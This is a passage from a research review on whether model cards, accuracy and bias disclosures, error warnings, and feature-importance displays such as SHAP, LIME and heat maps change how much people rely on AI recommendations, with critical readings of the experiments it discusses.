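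Researchers can use fewer participants if they include more wrong recommendations. In *Misplaced Trust*, each person saw 12 wrong recommendations and also served as their own comparison by answering questions both with and without the videos. But an AI that is wrong half the time is unlike most real products, and people who notice how often it is wrong may stop believing its documentation.

### Cards combined with lessons or heat maps

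A card might work better if people had to practise using it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, combined a short "human-AI card", closely modelled on a model card, with a series of lessons. In one task, people had to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The card reported that the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%, and it gave the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image:

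| Kind of image | AI accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |

The most important weakness is in the last row, where the AI does worse than the average person. But a user can't look up the right row, because they are trying to decide whether the image contains any traffic lights. They would have to use the error rates to work out how far to trust each of the AI's answers. The AI misses a light in 38% of images with one to four lights, and reports a light in only 14% of images with none. If images with and without lights are about equally common, the user should be more suspicious when the AI finds no light than when it finds one. Few people are likely to work that out from a table. The rows on cars, pedestrians and weather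 are easier to apply but differ much less from the average.

In each lesson, people judged an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read a description of similar images with advice on whether to rely on the AI for them. This onboarding raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and onboarding had no effect.

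Neither result shows what the card contributed. Mozannar and colleagues showed it in all their studies and used it to introduce the lessons, so they never compared people who had only the card with people who had nothing. The lessons seem more likely to have caused the improvement, since they gave people practice and feedback. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe for themselves where the AI was weak, and only half did so accurately. Those who did made significantly better decisions.

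*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model card alongside a feature importance display. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK assessed an AI that looked for melanoma, a skin cancer, in 15 images. For each image, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

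Beforehand, the researchers had given each of five groups a different introduction. The first group saw no examples. The second saw confident predictions from the AI, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned about a limitation: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the patient's skin was the same.

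Only the introduction with the limitation reliably affected calibration, or how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's actual performance. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising because participants did not know the correct diagnoses. The set of images a person received explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. This may be partly because people gave similar ratings whatever they saw, which would make them appear well calibrated when the AI did about as well as they assumed and badly calibrated when it did not.

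Ventura and colleagues measured trust and estimates of accuracy, but participants didn't have to accept or reject a diagnosis. They all saw the heat maps too, so the experiment can't show whether the introductions would have worked better or worse without them.

To test whether a model card and a feature importance display affect reliance differently together than separately, researchers would need four groups: one with the card, one with the display, one with both and one with neither. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with reliance as the outcome. The combination could plausibly have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose a card warns that a skin cancer model sometimes reacts to pen marks that doctors draw next to a mole. A doctor who has read this and sees the heat map highlight a pen mark has a specific reason to reject the prediction. Without the card, the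 doctor might not realise that the mark matters, and without the heat map, they could not tell whether it had influenced this prediction. But if the doctor forgets the warning, the card and the heat map may simply reassure them.

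## Effects of disclosing accuracy, training data, limitations and biases

Testing one item of a model card at a time can show which parts are worth keeping. Even a large experiment on a full card would not show this, because the card contains many kinds of information. Researchers have tested single items most thoroughly for accuracy, while much of what they know about training data and limitations comes from questionnaires.

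### Accuracy

Developers measure a model's accuracy on test data, but the model may do better or worse in use. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a stated accuracy figure changes how often people follow a model, and whether the figure still has an effect once they have seen the model perform. In all three experiments, online workers judged 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer.

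The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy, and the rest read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built a model with each accuracy, and the four models made identical predictions for the 40 dates. Those predictions were right 80% of the time. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's.

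People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those who read that it was 60% or 70% accurate or saw no accuracy figure. The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained.

| | Before seeing the model's score | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching to the model's prediction after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Final agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
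| Stated trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Even the largest of these effects is small, and it shrank by about four-fifths after participants saw the model's actual score once. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no significant difference, so a lack of incentive probably doesn't explain why the effects are small.

The second experiment (757 people) varied how well the model did in the first half. When it scored 100%, people who had read that its accuracy was 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60%. When it scored 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. But in the third experiment (1,042 people), stated accuracy still affected reliance after a score of 55%, probably because the researchers had widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90%. The observed score affected reliance whichever figure people had read.

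Yin and colleagues counted right and wrong recommendations together, so their measures don't show whether a higher figure made people better at telling them apart. In principle, it could help. Suppose a person has a probability $c$ of being right on a yes-or-no question, the model has a probability $a$, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree,

$$P(\text{model is right}) = \frac{a(1-c)}{a(1-c) + (1-a)c}$$

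When a person and a model disagree, the model is more likely to be right exactly when its accuracy, $a$, is greater than the person's confidence, $c$. Someone who is 90% sure should overrule a model with 80% accuracy, which has a 31% chance of being right when they disagree, but should follow a model with 95% accuracy, which has a 68% chance. Someone who is 60% sure should follow either model. People can therefore use an accuracy figure to decide how sure they need to be before they overrule the model, even though the figure is the same for every case. This only helps people who can tell when they are likely to be right.

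In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) compared the final decisions of people who did and did not know an AI's accuracy. They used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could change their own. The researchers selected the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right in one, two or three of the five.

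| AI's accuracy | Final decisions, accuracy not disclosed | Final decisions, accuracy disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Worse than participants' own guesses | No longer worse |
| 40% | Slightly worse, but not significantly | No better than their own guesses |
| 60% | Better than their own guesses | Better than their own guesses |

Disclosure protected people from the worst adviser but made no difference with the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to participants' expectation that the AI would be about as good as the best adviser actually was. The benefit may be hard to obtain in practice, because the worst adviser was less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time, and few developers would publish a card admitting that about their product.

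What people expect of an AI may also explain why an accuracy figure sometimes raises reliance and sometimes lowers it. In the speed-dating task, people who read no figure behaved much like those who read 60% or 70%, so they had probably assumed an accuracy below 90%. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song in which participants accepted fewer recommendations when they learned that an AI was 80% accurate than when they learned nothing about its accuracy. These participants may have expected the AI to be more accurate.

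People who get no feedback may never correct a mistaken expectation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

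Jones and colleagues did not disclose the chatbots' accuracy, but their results suggest that doing so would be most useful to people who seldom find out whether a model was right. A doctor who rarely learns the final diagnosis, for example, may have only the developer's accuracy figure to go on, whereas a weather forecaster soon finds out how good a model is.

All these experiments concerned accuracy on the task people were doing. Cards for general-purpose models usually report scores on standard tests instead, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that such scores, for example 85% on MMLU, may mean little to everyday users.

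### Training data

Details of training data could help users work out where a model is likely to fail, but users may focus on the wrong ones. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. The size of the training dataset was among the strongest influences on their choices, while its relevance mattered less often. A large dataset could therefore impress readers of a model card even if the data had little to do with the task.

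In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested the effect of showing people an AI's training data. They showed 430 Americans a sample of the labelled photographs used to train a fictional AI that recognised emotions in faces. Either every label was right, or half of the happy faces were labelled sad and half of the sad faces were labelled happy. Some participants then saw the AI classify four new faces. It either got all four right, or got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong. The other participants saw no examples of its performance.

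Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then estimated how much this credibility in turn raised three kinds of trust:

- *cognitive trust*, the belief that the system is competent and reliable;
- *affective trust*, an emotional bond with the system;
- *behavioural trust*, a willingness to act on the system's judgements.

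The table gives these increases in points. They are ranges because the researchers also varied who appeared to have labelled the photographs, which made no significant difference.

| | No examples of performance | Unbiased performance | Biased performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive trust | 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | About 0 |
| Affective trust | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Behavioural trust | 2.3 to 3.0 | 1.8 to 2.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

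After people saw the AI fail on both Black faces, training data that looked good no longer made them think the AI was more competent. But it still made them more willing to act on the AI's judgements, which Chen and Sundar interpret as a sign of automation bias.

This interpretation goes further than the evidence. Behavioural trust was the average of three questionnaire answers, and nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. The mean score across the whole experiment was 3.06 out of 7, below the midpoint, so good labels may have reduced distrust more than they created blind trust. The wording of the questions could also partly explain the contrast between the types of trust. After the researchers dropped items that did not fit together statistically, their measure of cognitive trust consisted of five negative statements. People who have just watched an AI make racially biased errors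 might agree with any criticism of it.

The difference in labelling was also much larger than most cards would reveal. A dataset with half its labels wrong is obviously bad, whereas a real one might have 3% wrong or contain too few older patients. Evidence on these subtler problems is mixed. Chen and Sundar cite work by Anik and Bunt in which information about the people in a dataset helped users identify bias, but in their own earlier study, users could not tell racially balanced data from unbalanced data.

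### Limitations

In the melanoma study by Ventura and colleagues, described in the previous section, people who learned about the model's limitations trusted it more, although one might expect them to trust it less. The table shows how much people trusted the AI's predictions after each of the five introductions. The averages combine ratings of trust and trustworthiness, which were almost identical.

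| Introduction | Average trust, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No examples | 67 |
| Confident predictions | 70 |
| Unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the limitation | 73 |

The limitation was the AI's sensitivity to small changes in a photograph. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was significant, at six points, or about half a standard deviation. Estimates of the AI's accuracy rose by about the same amount.

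The participants who learned about the limitation had also seen two examples, so this comparison can't show whether they trusted the AI more because the warning made its developers seem frank about its faults or because of the examples. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example but no limitation. These two groups differed by only two points, which could easily be chance.

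The researchers measured calibration as the distance between each person's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases that person saw. The limitation group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The introductions had no reliable effect on scores from a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Differences between groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

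A general rise in trust can improve a person's calibration without making them better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of the cases one person sees and 60% of those another sees. If both raise their trust from 67 to 73, the gap between trust and accuracy shrinks from 13 points to 7 for the first person and grows from 7 to 13 for the second.

This also helps to explain why the cases people saw seemed so important. The five sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy, compared with roughly 3% for the introductions. But the sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which supports the simpler explanation given earlier, that people's ratings were similar whatever they saw. Ventura and colleagues instead take the calibration results as a sign that participants noticed how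 good the predictions in their set were, but if they had, their trust should have differed a lot between sets.

Participants could not apply the limitation to a particular case because they saw fixed images, which they could not rotate or brighten to check whether the prediction changed. A limitation such as "less accurate on moles under 3 millimetres wide" would have given them a reason to doubt some predictions more than others.

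Vered and colleagues ran an experiment that measured decisions instead of ratings. According to Vicente and Matute, participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations even though the researchers had informed them about its limitations and possible sources of error and told them they could contradict its advice.

### Biases

Users can sometimes correct for a bias if they know about it and can recognise whom it affects. This is harder when a model discriminates through a *proxy*, a fact statistically linked to a characteristic such as gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from an AI biased against women. Some saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the AI marked down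 graduates of women's colleges.

Every participant judged ten applicants, read about the AI's bias, and then judged ten more. They read that the AI had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and that this gap failed a common legal test of discrimination. Some of those who saw applicants' universities also received a chart showing which colleges had mostly female students. The others received only a general warning about proxies. More than half of the participants also saw a feature importance display throughout, showing how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the AI's prediction.

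The researchers measured whether people noticed the unfairness, and compared the rates at which they predicted on-time repayment for women and men.

| | AI used gender | AI used university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display alone | Noticed more, decided less fairly | Noticed no more, decided less fairly |
| Bias disclosed, no display | No significant change | No significant change |
| Bias and college chart, no display | Not tested | Noticed more, decided no more fairly |
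| Bias disclosed to people with the display | No significant change | Noticed more, decided more fairly |
| Bias and college chart, with the display | Not tested | Noticed more, decided more fairly |

The last two rows show fairer decisions after disclosure among people who had the display all along. The display had already made their decisions less fair. People who had both the display and the disclosure were more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. Disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the display.

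Participants' comments suggest why awareness did not lead to action. Some could not remember which colleges were for women. Others recognised the bias and still chose a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreeing with the AI. One reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

That remark was more reasonable in this experiment than it would usually be, because ignoring gender could make predictions less accurate. Goyal and colleagues had added gender to real loan records so that women repaid on time less often than men. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point when people with the display learned about both the bias and the colleges. Fair decisions were therefore not always accurate, so the fairness results can't be read as rates of overreliance.

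The experiment had only about 50 people in each group without the display, so it could have missed a modest effect of disclosure alone. Everyone read the disclosure after the first ten applicants, so practice may account for some of the change. Participants also used the disclosure immediately and answered questions to check that they had understood it, so someone who read about a bias on a model card weeks earlier would probably do worse.

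### Warnings about errors

A card could also simply warn that the AI makes mistakes. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI so that the researchers could see whether they had picked up its bias.

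The first experiment, with 175 students, compared telling participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong with telling them that 80% were correct. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third also included a group that read the warning but received no recommendations.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples after the AI was switched off |
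| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy. The results suggest this but don't establish it. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without a figure, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong". Kim and Song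 also found no difference between the two wordings.

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, although the task and the message were the same. When the two experiments are pooled, the warning reduced the error rate by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). The warning therefore probably helps a little, but most of the extra errors remain. In the third experiment, warned participants made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people working without the AI.

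The warning may also have helped people stop copying the AI's mistakes once the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, warned participants no longer did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that the warning helped.

Participants followed the AI's wrong advice even though most knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI reported noticing errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. In the first experiment, the group that received no accuracy figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but made the most errors itself, so it relied on the AI inappropriately despite having well-calibrated trust.

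The message seems to have done little harm. In the first experiment, all three groups made similar numbers of errors when the AI was right. However, people could do this task almost perfectly without the AI, so they lost little by rejecting its good advice. A warning that made a doctor doubt an AI's correct reading of a difficult scan could do much more harm.

### Which items have the strongest evidence

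The items below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that each one changes what people do, starting with the strongest. A highly ranked item can still do little to improve decisions.

1. **Accuracy.** Almost 3,800 people took part in the speed-dating experiments, which measured behaviour and found an effect in all three. The game-show experiment adds evidence that disclosure can improve final decisions, mainly when an AI is worse than people expect.
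2. **Warnings about errors.** Vicente and Matute measured how often people followed wrong advice, which is the outcome that matters most for automation bias. The benefit varied a lot between two nearly identical experiments.
3. **Biases.** Goyal and colleagues measured decisions as well as awareness, but only in one experiment. Disclosure improved fairness only among people who also had a feature importance display, and left them no better off than people with neither.
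4. **Limitations.** The melanoma study found a modest effect on ratings, in the direction of more trust. The brief lesson by Chiang and colleagues, described in the previous section, did reduce overreliance, which suggests that a limitation works better if people can recognise the cases it applies to.
5. **Training data.** Chen and Sundar found large effects on questionnaire answers after an unusually stark contrast in quality. In *Misplaced Trust*, where people did have to accept or reject recommendations, a video about the training data was one of four that together failed to improve accuracy.

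## Effects of showing feature importance

A model card gives the same information for every case. A feature importance display is a list, chart or heat map of the inputs, such as a loan applicant's debts or one area of an X-ray, that most influenced a single prediction. It could therefore give users a specific reason to doubt the recommendation in front of them, which most model cards do not.

A feature-importance display explains the model's output whether or not that output is correct. Users can spot a mistake only if they notice that the model has given too much weight to one factor or ignored another, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

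Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, distinguish *local* feature importance, which concerns one decision, from *global* feature importance, which concerns the model's decisions in aggregate. A chart of global importance is the same for every case, so a developer could include it in a model card.

### How the numbers arise

The calculation is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each input's contribution to a prediction is:

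$$\text{contribution} = \text{weight} \times (\text{this applicant's value} - \text{average value})$$

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model scores loan applicants and recommends a loan for anyone who scores at least 65. The average score is 70.

| Input | Weight | Average | This applicant | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +0.5 per $1,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | −5 |
| Existing debt | −0.8 per $1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | −8 |
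| Years in current job | +1 per year | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The applicant scores 70 − 5 − 8 + 4 = 61, so the model recommends refusal, and debt has the longest bar on the chart. If the loan officer knows that the applicant's employer is about to pay off the whole debt, the chart is useful, because without the debt the score would be 77. But the officer has to learn about the employer's plan from somewhere else, because the chart would look the same if the employer had no such plan and the applicant was certain to default.

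The chart is also easy to misread. An applicant with exactly the average income would have a contribution of zero for income, even though income strongly affects the model's predictions.

Most modern models are not linear, and the effect of one input depends on the others. A popular method called SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the prediction. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Suppose the average score is again 70, and the model's expected score is 60 if only the applicant's income is known, 66 if only the debt is known, and 50 if both are known.

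| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | −10 | −10 |
| Debt first | −16 | −4 |
| Average | −13 | −7 |

The averages add up to the full 20-point drop. With dozens of inputs, there are too many orders to try, so software often estimates the averages.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and displays the linear model's weights. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, warn that such approximations may be incomplete, imprecise or misleading. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that different methods can also produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

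For images, one approach calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the areas where it would change most. The resulting heat map shows which areas most affect the score, but not what in those areas affects it. For example, a highlighted patch on a chest X-ray doesn't show whether the model responded to fluid in the lung or to the rib in front of it.

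### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

A linear model is simple enough for people to inspect its weights directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing the weights helps people notice the model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. Each participant's model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The researchers built the models to make the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

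In the first experiment (1,250 people), participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was too high.

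Anyone who saw the weights could work out that the bathrooms added more than $1 million. Yet people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who did not (p = 0.003). Those who saw the two-input model with its weights estimated $1.48 million on average. They were also the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they accepted its mistake even though they understood how it worked.

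The second experiment (750 people) used prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people, and the pattern was the same. Showing the weights had a fairly small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second (calculated from the published test statistics). For ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model with its weights did not follow it significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. They would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

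In the third experiment (1,000 people), participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistake than those who did not. In the fourth, showing the weights made participants worse at correcting the mistake only if they had not seen a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. This fits the results, although they did not measure what participants paid attention to.

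Doctors know far more about diagnosis than online workers know about apartment prices, so they might make better use of a display of feature importance. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised trial with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the nine descriptions had no AI prediction, to measure how well the clinicians did by themselves.

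Predictions from ordinary models improved the clinicians' accuracy, while predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased reduced it, according to HealthDay (2023). The explanations were images showing what the AI had responded to, and they should have exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians recover from what the university calls a serious decline in performance.

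A clinician who saw bone highlighted in the image of a patient with suspected lung disease had good reason to reject the prediction. But the highlighting did not show that the model was treating signs of old age as signs of disease. The clinician had to work that out, and could instead have assumed the AI had detected something subtle.

Heat maps may add little even when the AI is not biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and practice may account for part of it because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

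Factory inspectors have benefited much more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps raised the share of circuit board defects that inspectors found from 82% to 93%. The inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and sound boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they worked just as fast. An inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing or crooked. The clinicians could not check a suspected pneumonia so easily, which may be why heat maps did not help them.

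### Effects on how often people follow the AI

Ahn and colleagues measured how far bar charts of feature importance move people towards an AI's prediction. They used the same speed-dating data as Yin and colleagues, and asked how likely each couple was to want a second date. Participants judged ten couples without AI, then saw the AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimate. Some saw a global chart made with SHAP, some saw a local chart made with LIME, and the rest saw no chart. Half of each group also learned after every revised estimate what the couple had really decided. The researchers measured reliance as the *weight of advice*:

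$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the AI, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards its prediction and 1 for someone who adopts it. The table shows how much each feature of the experiment raised the weight of advice, in standard deviations. The estimates are the midpoints of the published 95% confidence intervals.

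| | Experiment 1 (800 people) | Experiment 2 (711 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global chart | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Local chart | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
| Learning the real outcome | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the charts led to no robust improvement in trust, by which they mean reliance. Only one of the four estimated effects of the charts was significant, and the results depended on how the researchers treated first estimates that were already close to the AI's. But all four effects were positive and similar in size, and both kinds of chart increased reliance when the researchers combined the two experiments. The charts probably made people follow the AI slightly more, with an effect perhaps half as large as that of learning the outcomes.

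The charts did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. Among participants who never learned the outcomes, seeing the AI's predictions reduced errors by 14.6% without a chart, 17.0% with a global chart and 15.8% with a local one. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so a small increase in reliance should have reduced errors slightly, which is compatible with these figures.

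Matschak and colleagues argue that feature-importance charts can make people accept more wrong advice. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. 102 of them also saw a SHAP chart with the AI's answer. The model was 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time in the experiment. Participants got no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's.

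On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI made their decisions worse overall. The charts had no statistically significant effect on either kind of change. The published correlations imply that people with charts made about 0.3 more harmful changes each (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.7) and about 0.1 more helpful ones than people without them.

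The argument that charts do harm comes from a statistical model of questionnaire answers. People shown charts found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who did made more harmful changes. But among people who gave similar answers about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes.

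But Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the charts, and participants filled in the questionnaire after judging all the cars. Someone who had often deferred to the AI might describe it as competent and responsible to justify doing so. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that charts increase overreliance, although it can't rule out a modest increase. The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which a display made decisions less fair, is better evidence of harm.

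In *AI Trust*, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) report the most encouraging result, which comes from a game about mushrooms. They recruited 215 people and analysed data from 211. For each of 12 mushrooms, players saw features such as its smell and colour, along with an AI's recommendation to eat or avoid it. They then made a choice and learned whether it was a good one. Everyone played twice, once with an AI that had been 96% accurate in testing and once with one that had been 60% accurate.

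About a third of the players saw a LIME display with each recommendation. Another third saw *counterfactual* explanations, which describe how a mushroom would have to differ for the AI to change its recommendation. The rest saw no explanation.

| | LIME display | Counterfactuals | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated trust, from 0 to 7 | 4.98 | 4.60 | 4.50 |
| Recommendations followed, accurate AI | 93% | 84% | 84% |
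| Recommendations followed, inaccurate AI | 75% | 81% | 84% |

Players who saw no explanation followed the accurate and inaccurate AIs equally often, even though they learned the result of every choice. Players who saw the LIME display followed the accurate AI more and the inaccurate one less, so their reliance matched the quality of the system much better.

The study does not report separately how often players followed right and wrong recommendations, but its figures set a lower limit on overreliance. If the inaccurate AI was right on 60% of the mushrooms in the game, as it had been in testing, then 40 of every 100 recommendations were wrong. Players without an explanation followed 84 of every 100, so they must have followed at least 24 of the 40 wrong ones, or 60%. The same calculation for players with the LIME display gives at least 38%. The true rates could be higher, but the drop in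 the lower limit is encouraging.

de Brito Duarte and colleagues are less optimistic, and warn that explanations seem to lead to overreliance when an AI performs poorly. They base this on the questionnaire, in which the LIME display raised trust by a similar amount for both AIs. (A single question that asked directly about trust showed no significant effect.) But players with the display actually followed the inaccurate AI less than other players did. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have reached the wrong conclusion about overreliance.

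Feature importance may not have caused the improvement. The researchers suggest that the LIME display also showed players how uncertain each recommendation was. If so, a simple confidence figure might have worked as well. The game also gave players immediate feedback, so they could learn which smells went with poisonous mushrooms and notice when the display gave weight to the wrong features. The car buyers in the experiment by Matschak and colleagues had no such opportunity to learn.

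Knowledge of the subject may help in the same way. Ahn and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature importance slightly helped people match their trust to the AI's correctness, but only in a task they knew more about. Wang and Yin tested four kinds of explanation, and none helped in a less familiar task.

### Adding a written explanation to the chart

Many people find these charts hard to read. A SHAP summary plot, for example, uses the position and colour of hundreds of dots to show how much each input matters, in which direction and for how many cases. Truss and colleagues tested whether written explanations would help. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, seven published charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heat map of a circuit board. For each chart, the model wrote a short explanation of what the AI behind it does, how to read the chart and what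 the chart shows in that instance.

The 128 participants rated all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without it. Half saw the versions with text first.

| | Chart alone | Chart with text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I understand how the model works", out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the prediction, out of 5 | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both increases were highly significant (p < 0.001), and average ratings of understanding and trust rose for all seven charts. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were almost the same. In an earlier study with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, understanding rose by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30. The finding that such texts raise ratings therefore seems reliable.

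It is less clear whether the higher ratings were deserved, because participants did not have to show that they could read the charts and made no decisions with the AI's help. People whose ratings of understanding rose more also tended to report larger gains in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could produce this pattern by creating an illusion of understanding.

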